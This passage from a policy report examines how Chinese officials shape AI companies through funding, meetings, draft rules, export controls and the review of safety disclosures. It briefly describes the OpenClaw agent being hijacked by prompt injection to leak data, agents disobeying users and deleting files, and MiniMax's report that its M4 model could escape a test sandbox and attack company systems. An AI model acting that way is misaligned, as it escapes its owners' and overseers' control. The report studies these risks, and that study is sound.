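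The second round brought in more state money. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported in July that the company had suspended the round after remarks attributed to Liang spread online. Fan and Li's sources mentioned Liang's frustration at the online reports, not official pressure, though such pressure would be easy to suspect because the remarks concerned China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the United States. The round later went ahead and raised nearly $16 billion, with some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

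Company records published in November show that the partnership holding the new investors' shares owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and an entity under the state-backed broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7 percent of the round. China Telecom also invested. China Mobile's contribution works out to an indirect stake of about 1.3 percent in DeepSeek, several times the state AI fund's. The article gives no information about who votes the partnership's shares.

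DeepSeek is partly state-owned, as Graylin wrote in July, but Liang appears to remain firmly in control. The only special terms reported for the state AI fund are its voting rights and its freedom to sell its shares. There are no public reports that state investors required DeepSeek to test for dangerous capabilities or give officials access to models before release. Such a condition could exist without being publicly known, because DeepSeek has never published the terms of its first funding round and, as a private company, does not routinely have to. It is preparing to list its shares, and a prospectus would probably have to describe any special shareholder rights.

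Officials could influence DeepSeek without owning shares in it. Zhejiang's provincial government was reportedly screening the company's investors in early 2025, more than a year before the state AI fund bought shares.

### Invitations, travel and local favours

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders about the government's plans for the year. On 17 February he attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Jack Ma was there too, which many people took as a sign that his years out of favour were over. Singer and Sheehan note that such attention can bring financial support and a chance to influence the officials who make technology policy. Banks and local governments also notice who is invited. But a founder who has just met Xi will find it harder to refuse a request from a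 ministry.

According to Singer and Sheehan, officials have also told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States so that they do not inadvertently share sensitive information. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Such restrictions help the company keep its experts and a reputation for reliability, but its researchers miss out on conferences, foreign job offers and informal contact with colleagues. This may harm safety work, since some of those colleagues study how to test and control advanced models.

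The Chinese-founded AI agent company Manus faced harsher pressure in 2026. The government barred Manus executives from leaving China while it investigated Meta's purchase of the company, Wang reports. It then blocked the purchase on national security grounds. Founders planning to sell to a foreign buyer now have to consider that the authorities might bar their executives from leaving the country.

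Local governments mostly influence companies through favours, such as computing power and introductions to leaders. During the enthusiasm for OpenClaw in early 2026, cities offered free computing credits and cash rewards to businesses that used it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Several national agencies considered OpenClaw dangerous. A start-up that depends on this help has good reason to support whatever the city promotes.

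### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw, open-source software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, connects a language model to a user's files, email, calendar and other programs so the model can act on instructions such as "answer my routine messages". It runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server. Chinese users called it "the lobster" after its mascot and referred to using it as "raising lobsters".

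The same access makes the agent risky. Someone can hide instructions in a web page that trick the agent into sending out private data, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent can also misunderstand its owner. Chinese users who called themselves "lobster victims" reported that it had deleted documents or disobeyed orders.

Official warnings began with MIIT and spread to other agencies:

- **5 February 2026:** MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions, according to AI Safety in China.
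- **Week of 9 March:** CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that poor settings could expose users to attack. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) interpreted the official warnings as an attempt to cool the craze.
- **By 11 March:** Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal, as Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some of the bans covered personal phones on a company's network.
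- **11 March:** MIIT's platform published six things to do and six to avoid. Tom's Hardware reported that agent providers and security firms had helped to prepare the advice, which included using the latest official version and granting as few permissions as possible.
- **13 March:** A centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were open to the internet and that remote access did not require a password or other check. It added that agents might ignore their users, delete data or take control of devices.
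- **Later in March:** The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

Most of this was advice to users. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines that included instructions for cloud companies, which rent out the servers many people use to run OpenClaw. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that these companies were called on to assess security, strengthen the basic protection of their servers, build in safeguards, and protect data and the software supply chain. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covered choosing a cloud environment, installation and removal.

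The AIIA treated cloud companies as the main point of control. It collected their best practices and ran security tests. The AIIA (2026) also published a deployment guide that CAICT wrote with Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It asks providers to:

- use containers or sandboxes, which keep the agent away from the rest of a computer, where needed
- turn off high-risk tools by default
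- require a person to confirm risky actions such as changing data or running scripts
- keep records of what agents do and offer alerts for suspicious behaviour
- report software flaws to an MIIT database
- delete the service and its data completely when a customer stops using it.

These practical measures address specific failures. For instance, a confirmation step can stop an agent from deleting a folder after misreading an instruction. But the guide is a checklist for companies to apply to themselves, and several companies that helped write it sell the services it covers.

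It is harder to establish what cloud companies changed. Caixin Global (2026) reported on 20 March that their products often ran OpenClaw in an isolated cloud environment instead of on the customer's own device. Huawei Cloud described the risks before its installation instructions and advised customers to keep the agent separate from existing services. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* gave security advice, and its *OpenClaw integration guide* explained how to add an Alibaba product that checks the model's inputs and outputs.

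No public evidence shows that the companies took any of these steps in response to a particular official request. They also had commercial reasons to take them. Cloud companies sell isolated environments for running software, and a hijacked server causes trouble for its owner as well as for the customer. Records of when the products changed, or an account from someone inside one of the companies, would help to separate these motives.

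The warnings did not stop companies from promoting OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reported that by 14 March, more than five weeks after MIIT's first alert, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had adopted it or a similar product for their cloud services. Caixin Global described new web and phone versions that did not require coding skills. Officials had mostly asked for safer use, so this expansion was not open defiance. Still, Chinese technology companies do not always retreat when an agency expresses concern, especially when city governments are paying people to do the opposite.

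### Why companies comply in advance

Relational pressure works because a company depends on officials for many different things. Suppose a start-up needs a filing accepted this month, money from a state fund in the autumn and permission to list its shares next year. An official who dislikes one of its products may have no legal power over that product but could know the people who decide these other matters. The start-up cannot tell whether the official would use those connections. If removing a feature would do little harm to the business, the start-up may as well remove it.

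In *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its large technology companies, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why official wishes are hard to predict. She describes a hierarchy with the top leaders above the agencies and the agencies above the companies. Leaders often give broad signals, and agencies compete to show that they have understood them. Agencies hesitate to intervene when leaders want growth, but when leaders show displeasure, several agencies may act at once and go further than the leaders intended. A company may therefore be punished this year for something it did without penalty last year.

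In *Amplifying Silence* (2012), Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid studied how similar uncertainty affected Chinese lawyers and journalists. Because they could not see exactly where the political limits were, the lawyers and journalists told one another stories about colleagues who had crossed them, usually ending with advice to be more careful. Stern and Hassid call these stories "control parables", and the fall of Jack Ma could easily serve as one for company founders. The study's evidence comes from individuals, though, and a company with lawyers, lobbyists and thousands of employees has better ways to find out what officials want.

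If this explanation is right, companies should do the most where officials visibly care, most obviously on content. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams have audited companies, focusing strongly on answers to politically sensitive questions. An employee who lets a forbidden answer through can imagine being called to a meeting about it, but probably few have seen officials punish a company for failing to test whether its model could deceive people.

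Compliance in advance could discourage some safety work. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Chinese companies once had wide freedom to set their own policies on frontier risks but may now hesitate to depart from the party's unwritten norms. A laboratory might worry that publishing an alarming test result would embarrass its local government or reveal what its model can do. There is no documented case of a company withholding a result for this reason, but such a decision would probably leave no public record.

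### Which channels concern safety?

The cases above give a rough idea of what each channel is for:

| Channel and case | Main official concern | Safety measures requested |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about deepfakes and voice apps, 2021 | Public opinion and deception | Security assessments and corrections |
| Interviews about Nvidia chips, 2025 | Industrial policy and supply security | None reported |
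| Campaign against AI misuse, 2025 | Content, fraud and privacy | Removal of harmful tools, labels, data checks |
| OpenClaw warnings, 2026 | Cybersecurity and unreliable agents | Isolation, fewer permissions, security assessments |
| ByteDance's party work, 2018 | Loyalty and content | More content reviewers, offered by the company |
| Special share in ByteDance, 2021 | Content | None reported |
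| State investment in DeepSeek, 2026 | Industrial policy | None reported |
| Leadership meetings, 2025 | Growth and loyalty | None reported |
| Travel guidance, 2025 | Secrecy | None reported |
| City support for OpenClaw, 2026 | Growth | None reported |

Officials are known to have requested safety measures only through interviews, campaigns and public warnings. They use these channels openly, so these requests are easier to find, and private ones may have gone unnoticed. But state investment and travel guidance have other obvious purposes, so counting them as safety policy would require positive evidence.

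The OpenClaw warnings came closest to frontier risks. When an agent ignores its user and deletes files, that is a small, everyday failure of control, and limiting the agent's permissions would also help with a more capable system. But the agencies were responding to ordinary hacking and faulty software already in use, and they did not ask companies to show that a future model would remain under control.

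### When closeness protects a company

Officials may be more lenient with a company they depend on. Singer and Sheehan describe how local governments and state-owned companies rushed to use DeepSeek's models in 2025, partly to show that they shared the national leadership's priorities. Doctors used the models to help plan treatment, and officials used them in searches for missing people. If tests then revealed a serious fault, the officials who had bought the system would have to admit a mistake, so they might prefer a quiet repair to a public suspension.

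State ownership creates a similar conflict. If a regulator suspended DeepSeek's chatbot, it would now reduce the value of shares held by a national investment fund and a large state telephone company. Secrecy adds to the problem, because employees who cannot travel, and who may be handling state secrets, are less likely to discuss a dangerous test result with outside experts.

Zhang makes a broader version of this argument in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The Chinese state regulates AI companies but also supports them as an investor, customer and supplier, and Zhang argues that its apparently strict rules give the public little protection. Lenient regulation may help companies grow, but it could also delay action until after a serious accident.

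The evidence from older industries is better. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared worker deaths at Chinese companies with and without senior managers who had held high government posts. The death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high. Connected companies also had fewer reports of major safety violations, but only in years without a fatal accident. This suggests that connections helped companies avoid costly precautions before an accident but did less to protect them once people had died.

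An AI laboratory is very different from a mine or a chemical plant, and there is no documented case of a regulator ignoring a known danger at DeepSeek. A favoured company also has reasons to be careful. It can lose favour suddenly, as Alibaba did, and a scandal at a national champion would embarrass more senior people than one at an obscure start-up.

Fisman and Wang also found that the difference in deaths was smaller in provinces where officials' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. The closest equivalent for local leaders who support AI companies is social stability. A dangerous model would count against them if it caused public disorder, but they get little credit for finding the danger before release.

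## How far can companies resist or reshape what the state asks?

Chinese AI companies rarely defy the government openly, but they do argue with it. The best time to argue is before a rule is final, and regulators usually publish a draft and invite comments. In the three cases below, the final rules were mostly easier on companies than the drafts, although the rules on companion chatbots became stricter about children.

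| Rule and subject | Draft | Final text | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023: quality of training data | Ensure that the data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take "effective measures" to improve these qualities | Easier |
| Generative AI measures, 2023: political content | All training data must comply with information controls | Output that the public can see must comply | Easier |
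| TC260 security standard: sources of training data | Keep a blacklist of sources and never train on them | No blacklist | Easier |
| Companion AI measures, 2026: scope | All "human-like" AI | Only services that offer continuous emotional interaction | Easier |
| Companion AI measures: users in danger, such as suicidal users | A person must take over the conversation | The company must intervene, offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Easier |
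| Companion AI measures: settings for minors | One "minor mode" | Several modes for different ages, and parental consent for under-14s | Stricter |
| Companion AI measures: virtual partners and relatives for minors | No complete ban | Complete ban | Stricter |

### Training data

*Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, compares the April draft and July text of the 2023 duty on data quality. The July wording made compliance possible. Training data can include billions of web pages, and under the April draft a single false page could have put a developer in breach. Under the July text, the developer can show an inspector its filters, even if they missed that page.

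The April draft also required training data to reflect "core socialist values". Many early Chinese models used open ones such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included material from Reddit and Wikipedia that is censored in China. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), the draft rule would have delayed Chinese companies' new models by months. In the final measures, the CAC applied its information controls to what the public could read, which was probably what it cared about most.

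TC260 later brought back part of the demand through its sampling limits on "illegal and unhealthy" content. This replaced an impossible duty with one that companies can check they are meeting.

TC260's first draft required companies to blacklist bad sources and use nothing from them. Later drafts dropped this requirement, but that was a smaller concession than it seems, because the sampling limits still keep companies away from the worst sources. The change spared companies from keeping a formal list that an inspector could compare with their data.

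### Companion chatbots

The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI on 27 December 2025. They targeted products such as Xingye, a popular companion app from MiniMax, and the danger that users would become dependent on them. Under the draft, companies could not have "design goals of replacing social interaction" and had to build emotional profiles of users so that they could step in if someone seemed likely to self-harm.

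The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the main changes. The agencies exempted everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants, renamed a chapter on "service regulation" to include "promotion", and added childcare to the uses the state encourages.

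The change to the duty towards suicidal users could matter most for safety. A human who takes over a conversation might save a life, but a company with millions of users would need trained staff on call at all hours. The final wording gives companies more room to automate the response, though perhaps not much more in practice. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Li (2026), a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, still describes the final rules as requiring companies to pass emergencies to human staff. Companies that hear the same from their own lawyers will probably keep people on call.

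The agencies became stricter about minors. Besides banning virtual partners and relatives for them, they prohibited content that might lead children to copy unsafe behaviour, experience extreme emotions or develop bad habits. No change between the draft and final text of the 2023 measures or the TC260 standard went so clearly against companies.

Companies also had a lot to lose from the draft's Article 15, which would have stopped them from training models on users' conversations without "separate consent". Under the existing standard, chatbots can have this permission on by default if users can reach the off switch in four clicks or fewer. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has such an opt-out. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm whose commentary Ding translated, asked readers whether they would agree if Doubao requested permission as soon as they opened the app. Chen He expected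 AI companies to object collectively, because good training data is scarce and conversations help improve their models.

The list of changes in AI Safety in China mentions neither the consent clause nor the draft's demand that training data reflect "core socialist values", which Ding had expected the CAC to weaken. The list covers only selected changes, so an omission proves little about whether either clause changed.

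When the softer rules took effect in July, Li reports, some major platforms suspended features that let users role-play with human-like AI characters, pending further review. Li does not name the platforms but attributes the suspensions to the number of new requirements. This is fairly direct evidence that even the softer rules changed what companies offered. Whether the suspensions made users safer depends on what those users did instead, since a lonely teenager could move to an app with weaker safeguards.

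### Helping to write the standards

A company can also influence a rule by helping to write the standard that sets its numerical requirements, which largely determine the cost of compliance. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did this with the 2025 security standard.

TC260 named its drafters again in January 2026, when it published a draft guide to using AI safely in any industry. The list of organisations begins with 16 public bodies, state-backed institutes and state-owned banks. Six technology companies follow:

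- Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business
- Kuaishou, which runs a short-video app
- Alibaba Cloud
- Huawei
- Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars
- Ant Group.

Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei all sell cloud services. For AI run in a public cloud, the guide recommends encrypting data, isolating each customer's software in a secure container and keeping logs that auditors can check. Large cloud companies tend to offer these already. If they help define good practice, they can make sure it resembles their own products, while a smaller rival may have to build something new.

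Drafters also learn early what regulators will want, and they can explain what is technically possible, which regulators need because the companies know more about their own systems. The resulting text isn't necessarily weak. The January draft tells organisations to plan for one-click human takeover, rollback to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. It is gentler on compensation, and where AI could injure people it only "encourages" organisations to arrange unconditional relief for victims of serious accidents.

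The list does not show who proposed or opposed any clause, so the word "encourages" may not reflect the companies' influence. State-owned banks, which also use AI, might have wanted the same wording. Companies are also not the only outsiders involved. TC260's new working group on AI safety has admitted Concordia AI, which publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter and is mainly interested in reducing the risks.

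### The dispute over model exports

In mid-2026 officials began to discuss limits on the companies' foreign business, which is very valuable to them. Chinese customers pay little for text models and general assistants, according to Graylin and colleagues, and a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad.

The Ministry of Commerce led closed-door meetings in June and early July, attended by Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and officials from the NDRC, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The participants discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open and unreleased ones. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

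Reuters relied on three anonymous sources, and its report contains no objections from the three companies, which didn't reply to its questions. The companies had obvious reasons to object, but what they told the ministry is unknown. Later in July the Financial Times reported that officials were consulting major firms and that the possible controls also covered training data and chip designs, according to Pakistan Today's *China weighs tighter export curbs on AI and chips* (2026).

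On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

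Most ordinary business would continue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the exemptions, which would affect the Hangzhou start-up with the Lantern chatbot as follows:

| What the start-up does | Treatment under the October proposal |
|---|---|
| Lets a customer in Jakarta use Lantern through an API, website or app | No export control |
| Installs Lantern on the customer's own servers in Jakarta | Controlled if the model contains restricted technology |
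| Publishes the weights of a new model that contains restricted technology | Controlled, with simplified licensing for open-source technology |
| Leaves weights online that it has already published | No export control |

The October proposal was much milder than the ideas in the July report. Officials had discussed limiting foreign access to models in the summer, but the proposal explicitly exempted access through online services, which protected the companies' main source of foreign income. Graylin and colleagues had suggested in July that the planned restrictions might be narrower than a general move to closed weights, and the October text supports their view.

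Lobbying could explain the difference, but the state also had its own reasons to be lenient. Open models win China goodwill and bring business to its cloud companies, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out. They also put pressure on American companies that charge high prices. Some of the leniency may also predate the meetings. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their proposal. The October proposal has a similar structure, with most technology unrestricted, some restricted and a little banned.

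The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as by AI that could write and modify malicious software on its own. It also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). After the summer's reports, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* had found it unclear whether officials were worried about models behaving dangerously or about know-how leaking abroad. The exemptions suggest that leakage mattered more, because a hacker can also misuse a model through an API but cannot easily copy the technology that way.

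The public could comment until 15 November, but from 16 October exporters already had to register certain transfers of technology abroad. By 22 October, more than three weeks before the consultation closed, DeepSeek and MiniMax had apparently completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as the source.

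In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. The quick registrations fit this view, because the companies kept their right to publish and the government gained a procedure it could tighten later.

### Is pushing back part of the job?

Ding thinks Chinese companies can resist the government, and that many China watchers get this wrong. For a compliance manager or policy strategist at a Chinese company, he writes, "pushing back against the government is just part of the job." His strongest example comes from the Financial Times, which reported that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over data on their customers' loans to a national credit-scoring scheme.

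But that refusal dates from 2019, before regulators halted Ant's share listing and fined Alibaba. A company might be more reluctant to refuse today. The changes to draft rules are more recent and support Ding's argument better, although they show a more modest kind of resistance, in which companies accept that the state will regulate them and argue about the details.

Wang contrasts China with the United States, where courts, journalists, unions, parents' groups and digital rights organisations all try to influence AI policy, often opposing both the government and the companies. In China, experts can advise and citizens can complain online, but they cannot organise independently to apply pressure. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a proposed national internet ID would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

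Ding and Wang can both be right. A lawyer at ByteDance may persuade an official to reword a consent clause, while a parent who thinks the clause is already too weak has no independent organisation to join. This affects safety because companies mostly argue for rules that are cheaper to follow. In the United States, parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, which creates pressure for stronger protections. In China, officials themselves decided to ban virtual partners for minors. Wang accepts that Beijing can act quickly against products it considers harmful, but if officials overlook a danger, there may be no powerful group to press them to address it.

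Leaving China has been another way to avoid official demands. In a New York Times article that Ding quotes, founders in Hangzhou said they could either take government money and build for the Chinese market, or raise enough money themselves to open an office somewhere like Singapore. Most could only afford to stay. Leaving became riskier in 2026 because the authorities investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law.

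### Why do drafts become softer?

Companies may be able to reshape rules by lobbying. Alice Zhu, a partner at the law firm Fangda Partners who has represented Alibaba, says in The Star that some influential technology companies have succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage. She is well placed to know, but the article does not say which clauses they changed, and lawyers who advise large companies benefit when people believe that lobbying works.

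Regulators may also correct their own mistakes. *AI Safety in China* predicted that the CAC would drop the companion app rules that would be hardest to apply at scale, and the CAC did drop some of them. If outsiders could see from the draft that these rules were impractical, the CAC's own staff could have seen it too. This explanation also fits the parts that became stricter, since a regulator that spends four months studying companion apps might find new dangers as well as unworkable clauses.

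Economic policy best explains the 2023 measures, which the NDRC co-signed while the economy was weak. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues in The Star that the party depends on growth for its legitimacy, so it avoids AI rules that would scare away investors. But regulators sometimes put safety ahead of growth. Carmakers had expected approval for certain self-driving systems in 2025 and were preparing to mass-produce the vehicles, but regulators slowed the approvals after three university students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using assisted driving.

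These explanations overlap, because a company's best argument is probably that a clause is impossible to follow or bad for growth. An official who accepts that argument is responding to lobbying, learning from the company and making economic policy at the same time.

Comparing a draft with the final text shows what changed, but not who caused the change. A regulator might begin with a demand it expects to drop, so that companies feel they have won something. The companies' written comments, or accounts from officials who took part, would be better evidence.

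The comparison also misses any case in which companies persuade officials to abandon an idea before a draft appears, because the public record contains no trace of it. If nobody had told Reuters about the meetings on export controls, the October proposal would have looked simply like a new restriction, with no sign that officials had considered a much harsher one.

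## What safety work do Chinese companies do, and how well does it hold up?

Every Chinese company with a public chatbot has done some safety work, because its filing required it. Companies publish little about this work, so most evidence of its quality comes from outsiders who grade the companies' disclosures or test their models. Recent models do best at avoiding harmful text and less well at handling sensitive biology. Government testers have had little trouble using the most capable models to attempt cyberattacks.

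### What the companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for published safety results from nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. These companies released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had such a result by launch day, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

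These figures cover only published results, and companies may have tested many more models privately. A company sends its filing assessment to the regulator and doesn't have to show it to anyone else. The count also treats a minor release from 2021 the same as a 2026 flagship model. But late publication is a problem for open-weight models, since a result that appears a month after launch cannot help anyone decide whether to release the weights.

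Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and advertised its coding ability as close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. The company published no results on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

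The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI developers, describes some of the companies' internal work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have dedicated safety teams. At Alibaba, the team behind the Qwen models shares safety work with the group's security team. Alibaba has disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and the institute's reviewers thought it dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Z.ai has built some safety research into its products and has procedures for incidents and for risks from models that its own staff use. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

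Other companies have recently begun to reveal more. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's efforts to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task properly, and new limits on Moonshot's Kimi in offensive cyber work. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy for assessing and reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced ones, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

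Ma reports that, according to MiniMax, tests showed its new M4 model could break modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. MiniMax said the model could also find serious unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software, escape from a restricted test environment and attack the company's own systems. The company strengthened those systems and limited some of M4's abilities in the public version, offering them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions. Testing for dangerous capabilities apparently changed what MiniMax released. But the account comes from MiniMax through a state newspaper, and outsiders would need to check whether users can restore the restricted abilities by retraining the model.

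Companies have considerable freedom to decide how much of this testing to do. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview, summarised by ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, that Chinese rules for the most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The system depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

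### ByteDance's data department

In early June 2026, ByteDance began combining several data teams into a new department led by Adam Wang, a former TikTok executive. The department ranks alongside Douyin and the units that build ByteDance's models and AI apps. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* calls it the "AI data and security" unit. TechNode calls it "data and safety", presumably because the Chinese name includes *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Concordia AI calls it a "new safety department".

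Most of the department's reported duties involve supplying training data. It sets standards for the data, buys it, generates synthetic examples, and cleans and checks the results. ByteDance needs a large data operation partly because it rejects distillation, a cheaper method that trains a model on another model's answers. Cheng reports that more than 1,000 people helped evaluate data for the video model Seedance alone. ByteDance sometimes gives several teams the same problem and compares their results, and it requires a return-on-investment calculation for each data project.

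Some of this does serve safety. The department grew partly out of a team of about 100 people that included security and compliance staff, and Wang used to head platform responsibility at TikTok. Better data cleaning helps ByteDance meet the national standard's limits on illegal content and could remove information about weapons. But neither Cheng nor TechNode mentions red-teaming, tests for dangerous capabilities or any power to delay a release.

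On the available evidence, ByteDance's safety staff are a small part of a department whose purpose is to improve the company's models. They may be more important than they appear, because the details come from anonymous sources and ByteDance was still assigning roles.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The experts included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each graded only the domains within their expertise, and the institute averaged the grades.

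| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | C | C | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F |
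| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D- |
| **Overall** | **D-** | **D-** | **F** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** | **F** |
| **Score out of 4.3** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** | **0.33** |

(The institute's table gives OpenAI a C overall, but its text gives the company a C+.)

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms than in any other domain, beating Meta and xAI and finishing just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This domain includes safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military use, and it overlaps with Chinese regulation more than the other domains do. Alibaba's benchmark results were better than reviewers had expected.

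All three Chinese companies in the index failed its risk assessment category, whose indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. Another indicator is human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm. No company in the index ran such a trial on its current flagship model. The leading American companies had documented other tests, but the Chinese companies gave reviewers almost nothing to assess.

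None of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had published a frontier safety framework by June. The French company Mistral had no framework either and finished last overall, so weak disclosure is not unique to China. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received some credit for their safety teams and for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. Since the previous edition, Z.ai's grade had fallen from a D to a D- and DeepSeek's from a D to an F, while Alibaba Cloud's had stayed at D-.

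Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 35-question survey about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risks. But the institute still found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at the company. It also said that only OpenAI had explained how its outside tests related to internal use, but OpenAI had finished some of those tests only after its own staff had used the models widely.

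The institute's most serious criticism of all three Chinese companies was that their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership. It called on them to do their own safety research, arguing that complete deference to the government amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. According to the summary of Chinese rules given to reviewers, no binding national rule or standard on risk assessment explicitly addressed frontier risks, so companies that only deferred to the government would leave those risks untested.

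"Complete passivity" was always too broad a description, because the institute itself had found differences between the companies. It fits even less well after Z.ai's delay in August and DeepSeek and MiniMax's announcements in December, although official pressure may have prompted those steps too.

The index has several other limits:

- It relies mainly on public information, and the institute admits that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. This is a particular problem for Chinese companies, because they give much of their safety information to regulators.
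- The institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so reviewers had less to go on.
- Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern a G7 reporting process and a European Union code of practice. Chinese companies have less reason to join these than their American and European rivals do.
- Reviewers chose their own weights within each domain, and their individual grades are confidential. A D- could therefore hide a sharp disagreement, and the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means nothing.
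- The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. This may help explain why existential safety has its own domain.

The index is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of how their models behave.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

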